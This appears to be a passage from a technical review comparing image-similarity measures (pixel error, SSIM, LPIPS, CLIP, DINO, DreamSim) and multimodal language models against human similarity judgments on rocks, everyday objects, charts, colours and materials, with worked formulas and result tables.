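Averaged over six test sets, pixel error matched people's individual choices 63.2% of the time, SSIM 63.1%, and LPIPS with AlexNet 69.8%. The raw human consensus was 73.9%, which falls to about 67.4% after correcting for five votes per item. So on these patches, LPIPS agrees with a random person slightly more often than another person would. Its advantage was largest on the group of distortions that included shifts and warps, where it scored 73.9% and pixel error scored 59.9%.

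Most of the improvement came from the network rather than the human data. With every weight set to 1, AlexNet already scored 68.9%, while a network with random, untrained settings scored 64.3%. When the researchers used the judgments to retrain all of AlexNet, its score on the same kinds of distortion rose from 78.7% to 80.6%. But its score on the output of real image-processing software fell from 65.3% to 64.3%, so fitting a measure more closely to one set of human judgments can make it worse on another.

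### CLIP and DINO embeddings

CLIP and DINO, both from 2021, reduce a whole image to a single embedding. OpenAI trained CLIP on captioned images so that an image and its caption get similar embeddings. Facebook researchers trained DINO on images alone, to give similar outputs for different crops of the same image. Neither training process used human similarity judgments.

The usual way to compare two embeddings, u and v, is by the angle between them:

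cos(u,v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The top line multiplies matching entries and adds them up, and the bottom line multiplies the lengths of the two vectors. For embeddings of (3, 4) and (4, 3), the top is 24 and the bottom is 5 × 5 = 25, so the cosine similarity is 0.96 and the cosine distance is 1 − 0.96 = 0.04. The arithmetic is the same for real embeddings, which have hundreds of entries. Because each embedding summarises the whole image, two photographs of a dog can score as similar even if the dog is in a different part of each frame.

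### DreamSim

Fu and colleagues wanted a measure of image similarity that captures differences at a level between fine detail and category, such as pose, viewpoint, layout and the number of objects. They used the image generator Stable Diffusion to make 100,000 triplets. Each triplet had a reference image and two candidates, all made from the same short prompt, such as "An image of a" followed by a category. People then chose the candidate more like the reference, in up to ten rounds. The researchers dropped a triplet as soon as people disagreed about it, and kept only those with at least six matching votes. The remaining 20,019 triplets form the NIGHTS dataset and have about seven votes each. The researchers paid participants $4,780 in total for these choices.

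DreamSim joins the embeddings from DINO, CLIP and OpenCLIP (an open-source version of CLIP) into one long list and compares lists by cosine distance. Fu and colleagues adjusted the three networks using the NIGHTS choices, changing under 1% of each network's parameters. For each triplet, training tries to reduce this penalty:

L = max(0, 0.05 − (d₀ − d₁)·y)

where d₀ and d₁ are the distances from the reference to the two candidates, and y is 1 if people chose the second candidate and −1 if they chose the first. Suppose the distances are 0.30 and 0.28 and people chose the second candidate. DreamSim has the order right, but the gap is only 0.02, so the penalty is 0.03 and training widens the gap. Once the gap reaches 0.05, the penalty is zero and the triplet has no further effect.

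The table shows how often each measure made the same choice as people on the NIGHTS test triplets, where chance is 50%.

| Measure | What it compares | Human judgments used in training | Agreement on NIGHTS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixel error (PSNR) | Brightness at each pixel | None | 57.1% |
| SSIM | Brightness, contrast and structure in small windows | None | 57.3% |
| LPIPS (AlexNet) | Network features at matching positions | BAPPS | 70.7% |
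| CLIP | One embedding per image | None | 83.1% |
| DINO | One embedding per image | None | 90.1% |
| DreamSim | Three joined embeddings | NIGHTS | 96.2% |

Joining the three embeddings without adjustment gave 90.8%, so the human data added about five percentage points. DISTS, a relative of LPIPS that also compares texture across the whole image, scored 86.0%, more than CLIP. LPIPS may therefore do badly here largely because it compares only matching positions, which makes little sense when an object has moved or turned.

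These scores are high partly because the researchers removed the hard cases. If 90% of people would choose the same candidate in a triplet, the chance that seven people in a row would choose it is only about 48%, so the filter removed many fairly clear triplets along with the ambiguous ones. DreamSim's 96.2% on the remaining triplets does not mean that it would match 96% of customers' choices between two similar chairs. It also cannot be compared with the 69.8% that LPIPS scored on BAPPS, where people often disagreed.

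Real photographs provide better evidence. Fu and colleagues used five measures to search a collection for the images most like a given one, then asked people which result was most similar. On a set of everyday photographs, people preferred DreamSim's results 33.6% of the time and DINO's 28.1%, where chance is 20%. DreamSim was the most popular overall, but people chose another measure's result about two-thirds of the time. When the starting image was a sketch, DreamSim sometimes returned photographs with white or grey backgrounds instead of photographs of the object drawn.

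### Training objective and level of abstraction

Some networks match people much better than others. Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues (2022), in *Human Alignment of Neural Network Representations*, tested a wide range of the networks then available against people's odd-one-out choices about photographs of everyday objects. For each set of three photographs, they calculated the cosine similarity of each pair and took the image outside the closest pair as the network's answer. A network's agreement with people had almost no relation to its size or to its accuracy on ImageNet, the standard test of object recognition at the time (the correlation with accuracy was 0.10).

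The training data and the training objective, meaning the task the network learned to perform, did matter. Networks with the same design scored quite differently if their objectives differed, but design made little difference among networks with the same objective. Among networks that learned without labels, those that learned both to pull versions of the same image together and to push different images apart tended to do better than those that only learned to pull.

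The researchers then asked how much better an embedding could get with some help from human data. They multiplied each embedding x by a table of numbers, W, which can strengthen the features people care about and weaken the rest. The similarity of images i and j becomes Sᵢⱼ = (Wxᵢ)·(Wxⱼ), and the probability that people will see i and j as the closest pair in a triplet with k is

p = exp(Sᵢⱼ) / [exp(Sᵢⱼ) + exp(Sᵢₖ) + exp(Sⱼₖ)]

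For example, if the three similarities are 2, 1 and 1, the first pair has a probability of about 58%. The researchers chose W to make people's answers as probable as possible, with a penalty on large values, and tested it on objects not used in the fitting.

This linear transformation helped substantially. It also improved the match with two other datasets, in which people had arranged images on a screen, so W had captured more than the quirks of one task. The best networks reached 60% to 61.5%, compared with an estimated maximum of 67.2%. They scored about the same whether they had trained on 400 million images or as many as 6.6 billion, and Muttenthaler and colleagues suspected that more images alone would not close the gap. They tested models from 2022 and earlier, so their results may not hold for today's models.

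The best type of network also depends on how fine the distinctions are. Muttenthaler, Born and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and supervising vision models with multi-level similarity judgments*, collected odd-one-out choices at several levels of abstraction. Networks trained on images and text matched people best on broad categories, while those trained on images alone, without labels, did best on finer distinctions within them. The NIGHTS results fit this pattern, because all three images in a triplet come from the same category and DINO beat CLIP by seven points. After training on NIGHTS, the networks also matched people less well on choices between object categories.

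Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, broke down the image similarities in each of 162 vision models into 50 dimensions and measured how often each dimension turned up in the other models. When people looked at the images scoring highest on a widely shared dimension, they could usually say what the images had in common, which was mostly a kind of object or another concept. They could not interpret 78% of the least shared dimensions. Models with more of the shared dimensions predicted human similarity judgments better. This suggests that embeddings agree with people partly because they group objects by what they are, which helps less when all the images show the same kind of object.

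### Broad and narrow sets of images

A method that uses named dimensions to calculate similarity shows the same limit more directly. Researchers had already used 1.46 million odd-one-out choices to identify 49 dimensions, some visual and some related to meaning, that explain how people compare everyday objects. The method predicts a new image's value on each dimension from a network's output. It then calculates the similarity of two images as the probability that people would pair them, averaged over many possible third images.

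The combined predictions of eight networks correlated with people's judgments at 0.898 on 48 images of objects not used to fit the method. The correlation was as high as 0.843 on image sets where people had rated pairs or arranged images instead. People's ratings of the 48 images on the same dimensions predicted the judgments no better than a single network did (correlations of 0.838 and 0.848).

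The results were much worse on five sets that each covered a single category (animals, cars, fruit, furniture or vegetables). The correlation on these sets was never above 0.541, and comparing the raw embeddings usually worked better than using the 49 dimensions. This is probably because the original choices mostly compared very different objects, and telling a chair from a dog requires different information from telling one chair from another. For the furniture shop, the result on furniture alone is far more relevant than the 0.898.

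### Two comparisons from 2026

Chong, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing brain, human, and machine perceptual similarity of visual images*, covered far more models. They took 100 photographs, which make 4,950 pairs, and collected human similarity ratings from 0 to 6. They also calculated similarities from 573 vision models, 64 language models, and brain activity that another model predicted for each photograph. They compared the human ratings and the vision and language models with brain activity, but did not compare the models with people.

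Human ratings correlated more strongly with activity in the later stages of the brain's visual system (0.36 on average) than in the early stages (0.28). The language models had a similar pattern (0.27 and 0.19), but the vision models averaged about 0.18 for both. Chong and colleagues conclude that language models better capture the part of human similarity judgments that depends on meaning. This evidence is indirect, since two sources can each correlate with brain activity without agreeing much with each other. The vision figures are also averages over 573 models, so they give little information about the best ones.

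Li, Groos and Bent (2026), in *Aligned Machine*, built a benchmark that compares embeddings with people directly. Participants saw two pairs of items and chose the pair that was more similar. On 100 comparisons between pairs of images, four versions of CLIP and one of SigLIP, a similar model from Google, matched the majority's choice between 58.5% and 63.5% of the time, where chance is 50%.

That looks poor next to the scores on NIGHTS, but the task here was to judge similarity of meaning, and each image stood for a word from a list that language researchers use. People also disagreed a great deal. On the comparisons with more than ten judgments, some of which were between words, the reported spread of votes implies that two people chose the same pair only about 57% of the time. With only 100 comparisons, each model's score could also be off by about ten percentage points in either direction.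 The benchmark is therefore weak evidence about how well embeddings capture visual similarity, and it cannot show which of the five models is best.

### Charts and simple shapes

Most of these measures rely on networks that learned from photographs, so they may not work on other kinds of image. In *Seeing Eye to AI?*, Long, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2025) used data visualizations to test pixel error, multi-scale SSIM, LPIPS and features from older image-recognition networks, but not CLIP, DINO or DreamSim.

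The first test used 247 scatterplots that 18 people had sorted into groups of similar plots. A computer grouped the same plots using each measure, and the researchers compared its groups with people's. The best networks beat multi-scale SSIM on three of four scores, even though earlier researchers had tuned it on these plots and the networks had learned only from photographs. Scatterplots differ mainly in how the dots are spread out, which may be why features learned from photographs worked so well on them.

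The second test used simple marks that varied in size, colour or shape. For size, most networks' rankings of pairs had correlations close to 1 with rankings from people who arranged the marks on a screen, compared with about 0.7 for pixel error. For shape, no correlation was above 0.5. People treated a plus sign as similar to a diagonal cross, and a square as similar to a diamond, because one is the other rotated, but the networks gave these pairs large distances.

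The results for colour were harder to interpret. LPIPS matched people's overall order fairly well, but it put yellow and teal at about the same distance from green, whereas people judged yellow to be closer. Networks with random weights did almost as well, so training on photographs contributed little. When marks varied in both size and colour, people arranging them on a screen grouped them by colour first and size second, and none of the measures reproduced that order. Long and colleagues suggest that some of these judgments depend partly on ideas and associations, which a measure of visual features would miss.

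### What an MLLM has to add

An MLLM costs far more to run than any of these measures because each pair of images requires a separate question, or almost two million questions for the shop's 2,000 photographs. The extra expense can be worth it if the MLLM agrees with people more closely or can make a comparison that the cheaper measures cannot.

How much closer an MLLM could get to human judgments than existing measures depends on the images. On NIGHTS, DreamSim leaves less than four percentage points to gain. On distorted patches, LPIPS already does as well as another person would, and part of the remaining gap is due to chance. There is much more room for improvement on sets of similar objects, such as furniture, and on charts and symbols, where rotation or meaning affects what people see as alike. Tests of an MLLM should compare it with the strongest low-compute measure for the type of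 image involved, because outperforming SSIM on photographs of different objects proves very little.

The other possible advantage is that a user can tell an MLLM what to compare. A customer may want a chair with similar legs, whatever its colour. To get a distance for legs from DreamSim, the shop would have to collect judgments about legs and refit the measure, perhaps with a table of weights like W. With an MLLM, the user only has to change the question, although researchers would need to test whether its answers then depend on the legs as people's would.

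The shop could also combine the two by using an embedding to pick the 20 closest candidates for each chair and the MLLM to compare only those. This would reduce the number of questions to 40,000 if the MLLM rates each candidate separately, but the shop would miss any good match that the embedding left off the list.

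## Experiments in which models rate pairs of images

The simplest way to use an MLLM in place of human judges is to show it two images and ask for a numerical similarity rating. Sanders and colleagues tested this in unusual detail in their rock study. Besides measuring how closely the models' ratings agreed with people's, they examined which properties of the rocks the models' ratings reflected and whether those ratings could predict how people sort rocks into types.

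### The images and the ratings

The 360 photographs show 30 types of rock, such as granite, marble and obsidian, with 12 examples of each. The human ratings come from 253 students who knew nothing about classifying rocks, and were published in *Toward the development of a feature-space representation* (Nosofsky, Sanders and colleagues, 2017). Each student rated 465 pairs on a scale from 1 to 9, with one pair for each combination of two types and one pair within each type. A computer picked the particular rocks at random. The students gave 117,645 ratings in total, an average of fewer than two per possible pair of photographs.

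Sanders and colleagues had nine MLLMs rate all 64,620 pairs, one pair per prompt. The models were GPT-4o, from 2024, and Llama 4 Scout, four sizes of Qwen2.5-VL and three sizes of Gemma 3, all from 2025. GPT-4o's ratings were the probability-weighted means described earlier, calculated from its 20 most probable answers. The other models gave only whole numbers, so each model assigned each point on the scale to an average of more than 7,000 pairs.

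For comparison, the researchers also used CLIP and ordinary image classifiers, measuring the distance between each model's embeddings of the two images. When they averaged the similarities for each combination of rock types, the MLLMs matched people best, followed by CLIP and then the classifiers. Larger models generally did better, with some exceptions. The human averages are precise because all 253 students rated every combination, but they can't show whether models agree with people about individual rocks.

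Agreement on individual pairs was only modest for every model, but this is hard to interpret because people rate the same pair so differently. In another part of their project, Nosofsky and colleagues collected ratings of the same 435 pairs from 71 students. Different students' ratings of the same pair had a standard deviation of about 2 points, while the average ratings of different pairs had a standard deviation of only about 1.2. A single rating therefore has a reliability of roughly 1.2²/(1.2² + 2²), or 0.26. Even a model that perfectly predicted the average person's ratings would have a correlation of only about 0.51 with human ratings if each pair were rated once, and about 0.65 if each were rated twice and the ratings averaged.

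### Turning ratings into a map

Multidimensional scaling turns a similarity matrix into a map on which similar items lie close together. Suppose the similarity rating is 8 for rocks A and B, 6 for B and C, and 3 for A and C. The rocks fit on a line with A at 0, B at 2 and C at 5, where the most similar pair is closest together and the least similar pair is furthest apart.

A fourth rock, D, has a rating of 5 with B and 4 with both A and C. The only point on the line equally far from A and C is halfway between them, which is much too close to B. Placing D off the line, 3.5 above the halfway point, puts it about 3.5 from B and 4.3 from A and C. All six distances are then in the right order, and the map has two dimensions, which might be lightness and grain size.

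Sanders and colleagues had a computer adjust the positions of the 360 rocks until the order of the distances between them matched the order of the ratings as closely as possible. This version of the method uses only the order of the ratings. Adding dimensions improves the fit, but each one adds 360 coordinates, so some of the improvement may come from fitting noise. The researchers used eight dimensions because the existing human map had eight.

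The axes of such a map have no meaning at first, because turning the map leaves all the distances unchanged. Procrustes alignment makes two maps comparable by turning, flipping, sliding and resizing one until its points lie as close as possible to the matching points in the other. It could, for example, line up two drawings of the same town, one with north at the top and the other with east at the top. Sanders and colleagues did this in eight dimensions, then correlated the rocks' positions on each dimension with the human values.

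| Dimension | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Llama 4 Scout | Gemma 3 27B | CLIP | ResNet-50 classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lightness | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
| Grain size | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
| Roughness | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.66 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Shininess | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Organisation | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.61 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
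| Strength of colour | 0.77 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.66 |
| Red–green hue | 0.32 | 0.75 | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Possibly shape | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.56 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| Average | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.65 | 0.54 |

Organisation distinguishes rocks with neat layers or even grains from rocks that look like fragments stuck together at random. The alignment itself can create some agreement, because it is chosen to give the best fit, but with 360 rocks the effect is small. Even if each dimension could be fitted separately, a random eight-dimensional map would reach a correlation of only about 0.15.

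GPT-4o's ratings contained information about whether rocks were reddish or greenish, despite its low score for hue. When the researchers gave its map ten dimensions and aligned it again, the correlation for hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80, a larger rise than two extra dimensions could produce by chance. Hue had too little influence on the ratings to show up clearly in eight dimensions.

Sanders and colleagues suggest that MLLMs did better than embeddings because an MLLM processes both images together and can compare them directly. That is plausible, but the models also differ in size and training. A better test would compare one MLLM's pairwise ratings with the distances between its own embeddings of the separate images.

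### Rating one feature at a time

In an earlier study of the same rocks, *Comparing perceptual judgments in large multimodal models and humans* (Dickson, Maini and colleagues, 2025), models from 2023 and 2024 rated each photograph on ten features, one at a time. GPT-4o's ratings of red–green hue correlated at 0.84 with the average of 20 people's ratings. It apparently distinguished the hues well when asked about them, but gave them little weight when judging overall similarity.

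GPT-4o's direct ratings of how organised rocks looked correlated at only 0.61 with people's ratings, but the matching dimension of a map built from its similarity ratings reached 0.80. Dickson and colleagues looked at the worst errors and found that GPT-4 seemed to give high ratings to rocks whose small parts were orderly, while people considered the whole rock. Neither a longer prompt that stressed overall organisation nor nine example photographs helped. A model's similarity ratings can therefore capture a property that the model rates poorly when asked about it directly.

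In this study, GPT-4o was a good substitute for one person, but the average of ten people's ratings would have been better. The researchers compared each person's ratings with the average of the other 19, and GPT-4o's with the average of all 20. GPT-4o's weighted ratings matched the group at least as well as a typical person's did on all ten features. The difference was large for grain size (0.91 against 0.76) but tiny for organisation (0.67 against 0.66). However, when the researchers split the 20 people into two groups of ten, the groups' averages correlated more strongly with each other on every feature than GPT-4o's ratings did with the full group's average.

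The other models were weaker and less consistent. Ratings by Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from 2024, correlated strongly with people's ratings for lightness (0.86) but not for grain size (−0.02). Adding three example photographs, of rocks with fine, medium and coarse grain, raised the grain-size correlation to 0.53. The examples made little difference to GPT-4o.

### Predicting how people sort rocks

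Sanders and colleagues also tested whether the maps could predict how people had classified rocks in an earlier experiment. Participants had learned to sort 120 of the rocks into ten igneous types, such as granite and basalt. The researchers tried to predict how often people chose each type for each rock, a total of 1,200 proportions.

They made the predictions with an exemplar model of categorization, which assumes that people remember individual examples and compare each new item with them. *Contrasting Exemplar and Prototype Models in a Natural-Science Category Domain* found that this account fitted people's sorting of rocks better than the main alternative, in which people compare each item with one typical member of each category. The probability of assigning rock i to type J is

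P(J|i) = (1 − ε)·(Σⱼ∈J sᵢⱼ)^γ / Σ_K (Σₖ∈K sᵢₖ)^γ + ε/M

where sᵢⱼ = exp(−c·dᵢⱼ) is the similarity of two rocks at a distance dᵢⱼ on the map, and M is the number of types. The setting c controls how quickly similarity falls with distance, γ controls how strongly people favour the best match, and ε is the share of pure guesses.

Suppose a new rock lies at distances of 1 and 2 from two remembered pieces of granite, and 2 and 3 from two pieces of diorite. If c is 1, similarity is 0.37 at distance 1, 0.14 at distance 2 and 0.05 at distance 3. The rock's total similarity, summed before rounding, is 0.50 to the granites and 0.19 to the diorites. With no guessing and γ at 1, the model predicts that people will call the rock granite 73% of the time. If γ is 2, the prediction rises to 88%.

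The researchers used each map in turn, adjusting only these three settings. They then tried a version with 16 settings, which could change the weight of each dimension and used people's ratings on five extra features. In *Search for the Missing Dimensions*, Nosofsky (2019) had studied features that help people sort rocks but were missing from the human similarity map, such as porphyritic texture, in which small fragments sit in a fine-grained background. The table shows how much of the variance in people's choices each version explained.

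| Source of the map | Eight dimensions only | With weights and five extra features |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, revised prompt | 89.5% | 92.8% |
| GPT-4o, original prompt | 89.1% | 92.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 86.0% | 91.8% |
| People | 83.5% | 92.1% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 75.7% | 89.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 74.4% | 89.4% |
| CLIP | 72.9% | 89.0% |
| ResNet-50 classifier | 55.0% | 84.0% |

With eight dimensions alone, the maps from GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout predicted people's choices better than the map made from people's own similarity ratings. Adding the extra features and weights reduced GPT-4o's lead over the human map from six percentage points to 0.7 and put Llama 4 Scout slightly behind the human map.

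A map that closely matched the human dimensions did not necessarily predict people's sorting well. Qwen2.5-VL-72B had the highest average correlation with those dimensions, but its map explained much less of people's sorting than the human map did. Researchers should therefore test a map on the task they plan to use it for.

### Is the model's map less noisy than the human one?

Sanders and colleagues propose that GPT-4o's ratings gave a "denoised" version of human perception. People could rate only a small part of such a large set, whereas the model rated every pair under the same conditions. In a later summary on the page *Learning from infant perspective*, their group at Indiana University says lower noise is the most likely reason the predictions were better.

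The human map was certainly noisy, and better sampling seems to help. Nosofsky and colleagues made a separate map of the 30 rocks that 71 students rated in full, and compared it with people's direct ratings of features. For all six features they tested, the correlation was higher than on the map of all 360 rocks. It was 0.81 rather than 0.69 for organisation, for example, and 0.87 rather than 0.79 for grain size. But part of the improvement comes from the smaller number of rocks, because an eight-dimensional map of 30 points is much easier to fit to the ratings.

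But low noise cannot be the whole explanation. Qwen and Gemma also rated every pair, and embeddings from CLIP have no random error, yet all three predicted people's choices worse than the noisy human map did. GPT-4o's ratings must also have contained information that helps predict those choices.

GPT-4o may have weighted the dimensions in a way that happened to suit the sorting task. The three-setting model takes distances directly from the map, so it cannot give more weight to a dimension such as grain size. The larger version can, and GPT-4o's lead nearly disappeared when the researchers used it. But they added the weights and the five features at the same time, so the result does not show which of them reduced the lead.

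Another possibility is that GPT-4o recognised some of the rocks. If it identified two photographs as granite, it might have rated them as more similar than they looked. The students who rated similarity were beginners, while the people in the sorting experiment had been learning the types. A map that placed rocks of the same type closer together could therefore predict the sorting better without describing the rocks' appearance more accurately.

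Researchers could use the existing human data to check whether a model relies on rock types when it rates similarity. Students rated pairs of anthracite (a hard, shiny coal) and obsidian (a black volcanic glass) 6.47 on average, but rated pairs of rhyolite, a volcanic rock that varies widely in appearance, only 4.37. A model that relied on rock types would tend to rate the rhyolite pairs higher than people did and the anthracite and obsidian pairs lower. Researchers could look for this pattern across all 30 types.

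They could also test the role of noise without collecting new ratings, by keeping only as many of GPT-4o's ratings as there are human ones, adding random errors as large as those in the human data, and remaking the map. If the map's score fell from 89% to about 83%, noise would be enough to explain the gap. If it stayed near 89%, something else would have to explain it.

The most direct test would be to collect a better human matrix. The 120 rocks in the sorting experiment make 7,140 pairs, and ten ratings of each pair would raise the reliability from about 0.26 to 0.78. At the pace and pay assumed earlier, this would take people about 173 hours and cost about $1,730 before fees. If the new human map predicted sorting as well as GPT-4o's, the problem was sparse data. If it still did worse, GPT-4o's ratings would contain something that beginners' ratings do not. The new matrix would also show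 how well GPT-4o agrees with people on individual pairs, which matters more to someone comparing two specific images than the overall shape of a map.

Better human data exist for rocks of the same type. White, Daggett and Hout (2024), in *Similarity ratings for basic-level categories*, had 35 students arrange the 12 rocks of each type on a screen, which gave 35 distance measurements for each of 1,980 pairs. Comparing an MLLM's ratings with these distances, one type at a time, would show whether it can make fine distinctions when knowing the type doesn't help. Even a good model would not match the distances perfectly, because the students saw all 12 rocks together and had to place them in two dimensions.

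All these results come from images of rocks on plain white backgrounds. *A flexible behavioral method for measuring human and artificial intelligence alignment* describes other work in which GPT-4o and related models rated pairs of everyday objects. Nosofsky and Osth (2026), in *A multidimensional-scaling study of images from diverse everyday-object categories*, made human maps for categories such as apples and lamps, so researchers could try to repeat the rock study's comparison of maps on more familiar images.

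### Ratings that bunch at the low end

GPT-4o ranked the pairs of rocks by similarity in roughly the same order as people did, but it used the rating scale differently. With the original prompt, its ratings clustered towards the low end. Sanders and colleagues wrote a second prompt that told it to use the full range, to choose 4 or 5 when unsure, and to reserve 1 and 2 for rocks that differed in every meaningful way. This spread the ratings out, but they still did not match the human distribution.

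The two sets of GPT-4o ratings correlated at 0.923 and their maps were nearly identical, so the choice of prompt made almost no difference to the sorting predictions. But it would matter to anyone using a fixed cut-off, such as an engineer removing near-duplicates, because far more pairs would probably score above the cut-off with the second prompt.

Differences in instructions and context may explain part of the mismatch. Nosofsky and colleagues told their students to try to use the full range of the scale, but the original GPT-4o prompt did not. The students also saw hundreds of pairs and could learn how varied the rocks were, while GPT-4o saw each pair on its own. Nosofsky and Osth expected this kind of context to matter, so they switched between categories at random in their study. People who rate one category at a time may adjust their use of the scale to that category.

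Users who need the model's ratings to match people's in value can correct them with a sample of human ratings. If people give an average of 4.5 to pairs that the model rates near 3, the user can replace 3 with 4.5, and so on along the scale. The order of the pairs stays the same as long as the corrected values rise with the model's. The correction cannot separate pairs that the model rated equally, so it works better on probability-weighted means than on whole-number ratings. It also applies only to the model and prompt that produced the ratings.

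The Indiana group is trying to fix the problem by training models to match the full spread of people's ratings for each image and feature, as well as the average. If this works on new images, a model could also show when people are likely to disagree.

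## Experiments in which models choose which images are most alike

GPT-4o used the rating scale differently from people when it judged the rocks. Such a difference cannot cause disagreement when a model picks an image instead of giving a number. Researchers have compared models' choices with people's on images that range from photographs of unrelated objects to copies of one photograph with slightly different compression. One might expect agreement to fall as the images become more alike, because knowing what they show then helps less.

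### Different kinds of object

The largest collection of human odd-one-out choices uses photographs from THINGS, a database of 1,854 everyday objects. It contains 4.7 million choices from 12,340 people and covers roughly 0.44% of the about 1.06 billion possible triplets of objects. It extends the 1.46 million choices behind the 49 dimensions described earlier. Participants earned 10 cents for every 20 choices, so the 4.7 million choices cost about $23,500.

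In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024), Du, Fu and colleagues gave two models the same number of triplets. They showed the photographs to Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, a Google MLLM from 2023, and told it to focus on the object, with no other guidance on how to compare. ChatGPT-3.5 could not take images, so they gave it a text description of each object.

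The researchers then summarised each model's choices with 66 dimensions, the number that earlier work had found for people. Each object has a score of zero or more on every dimension, and most of its scores are close to zero. The researchers calculated the similarity of two objects by multiplying the objects' scores on each dimension and adding up the results. They converted the three similarities in a triplet into the probability of each choice with the same formula that Muttenthaler and colleagues used for embeddings. They fitted the scores to make the model's actual choices as probable as possible.

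Suppose there are only two dimensions, "food-related" and "red". A strawberry scores 1.5 and 1, a banana 1.5 and 0, and a fire engine 0 and 1. The similarity is 2.25 for the strawberry and banana, 1 for the strawberry and fire engine, and 0 for the banana and fire engine. The formula predicts that 72% of people will pick the fire engine as the odd one out and 21% the banana. Without the "red" dimension, it would predict 83% and 9%.

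Colour was one of the main differences between Gemini and people. People's choices produced dimensions for red, white and black, but Gemini's did not. In the example, a model like that would fail to match the choices of most people who group the strawberry with the fire engine. Gemini also divided some broad human groups into narrower ones, such as vegetables and headwear. Even so, 42 of its 66 dimensions correlated at more than 0.4 with a human dimension, compared with 31 for ChatGPT-3.5. Most of Gemini's dimensions had a simple interpretation, such as "animal-related" or "food-related", and some described shape or texture.

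Du and colleagues also report that Gemini's 66 dimensions predict its own choices on triplets left out of the fitting with 85.9% of the best possible accuracy. This shows that the dimensions summarise Gemini's behaviour well, but it doesn't measure Gemini's agreement with people.

A more direct comparison used every possible triplet of 48 objects to estimate the similarity of each pair. For Qwen2-VL 7B, a small model from 2024, the similarity matrix based on its choices correlated at 0.70 with people's. The correlation was only 0.42 when the researchers instead measured distances between the model's embeddings of the objects. The rock study had no such test. The result supports Sanders and colleagues' suggestion that MLLMs gain something by comparing images directly, though a different way of computing similarity from the embeddings might narrow the gap. Llama 3.1 8B, which received only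 text descriptions, reached 0.51, so knowledge about the objects also accounts for part of the match with people.

Newer models still fall short of people on individual triplets, even after training on human choices. In *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition*, E, Du and colleagues (2026) trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL, a model family from 2025, to give a choice and a reason for it. To find the reason behind a human choice, they removed each of the 66 human dimensions in turn and recalculated the probability of that choice. In the example above, removing "food-related" lowers the probability of picking the fire engine from 72% to 21%, a much larger change than removing "red". They therefore treat "food-related" as the reason, and a language model writes it out as an explanation used to train Qwen3-VL.

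On 453,642 held-out triplets, the three models matched people's choices 56.2% to 57.0% of the time. The best image networks from 2022 reached 60% to 61.5% with Muttenthaler and colleagues' fitted weights, against an estimated maximum of about 67%. So on this task, training a much larger MLLM was less effective than adjusting an embedding. One possible cause is that a single reason per triplet leaves out the weaker considerations that lead some people to choose differently. E and colleagues also trained on only about 80,000 triplets, a small part of the collection.

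Results for untrained models vary widely. *More Accurate, Less Human* (Athreya and Malladi, 2026) tested 30 MLLMs on THINGS triplets, showing them three numbered photographs in one picture, and scored each answer against the most common human choice. Seven were open-weight models, which anyone can download, with at most 8 billion parameters. None of these did better than a model that always names the same position. Ten of the 23 commercial models, including the smallest, GPT-5 nano, did better than CLIP, the best image network in the study.

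The 0.70 for Qwen2-VL may be consistent with the poor results for small open-weight models. Each similarity in that matrix averages choices over 46 different third objects, which removes much of the error in individual answers. A small model might therefore produce a reasonable similarity matrix from many choices and still be unreliable on any one of them.

People are also more consistent with themselves than with each other. Athreya and Malladi use the published test–retest figure for THINGS as their upper reference. That figure is 86.3%, compared with a 67% maximum for predicting the choices of people in general. Some of the gap may come from people remembering their earlier answers. The rest seems to come from individuals' steady preferences about what to compare, which a model that always gives one answer cannot reproduce.

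### Colour and material

Athreya and Malladi showed the models three plain marks in colours from a standard chart palette, so recognising objects could not help. They compared each model's choice of the odd one out with choices derived from 20 people's judgments. Eight commercial models did better than the best image network, which this time was DINOv2, a successor to DINO. But models from the same company differed in their agreement with people by at least 32 percentage points, so a model's maker is a poor guide to how well it will do. Success with objects did not reliably predict success with colours either, because the models' rankings on the study's different tasks were only weakly to moderately related.

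Material is harder to isolate because an object's shape affects how its surface looks. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, Wijntjes and Zhao (2025) kept the shape constant by making 32 images of one three-dimensional form in different materials. They presented 1,193 triplets to 18 people and to GPT-4o, asking for the odd one out in each. GPT-4o made the same choice as people in 47% of the triplets, where chance is 33%. Both people and GPT-4o tended to pick out a group of six images as unlike the other 26.

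Whether 47% is a good score depends on how often people agree with one another about these images. If two people would make the same choice half the time, GPT-4o matches a person almost as often as another person would. If they would agree 65% of the time, GPT-4o's score is less than halfway from chance to a person's score.

The disagreements followed a pattern. GPT-4o placed translucent materials far apart, while people saw them as similar. It also grouped colourless materials together, which people did not do at all. Wijntjes and Zhao speculate that people judge materials partly with handling in mind, and colour is irrelevant to handling. That would explain why GPT-4o gave colour too much weight here. By contrast, it gave hue too little weight when rating rocks, and Gemini Pro Vision had no dimensions for particular colours. Prompting a model to give colour more weight could therefore improve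 agreement with people on one set of images and reduce it on another.

GPT-4o's choices were also more consistent with one another than people's. A map with six dimensions reproduced all of the model's choices, while no such map fitted the human choices as well. But the model's choices followed a different pattern from people's, so a researcher who looked only at the model's data might mistake this consistency for a sign of quality.

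More recent models are much better at a related task. *AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) uses computer graphics to combine 135 materials with ten shapes and six kinds of lighting. In its simplest task, a judge sees a reference object and two candidates and picks the candidate made of the same material. The candidates have either a different shape or different lighting from the reference. This task differs slightly from judging similarity, because the correct candidate may not be the one that looks more like the reference.

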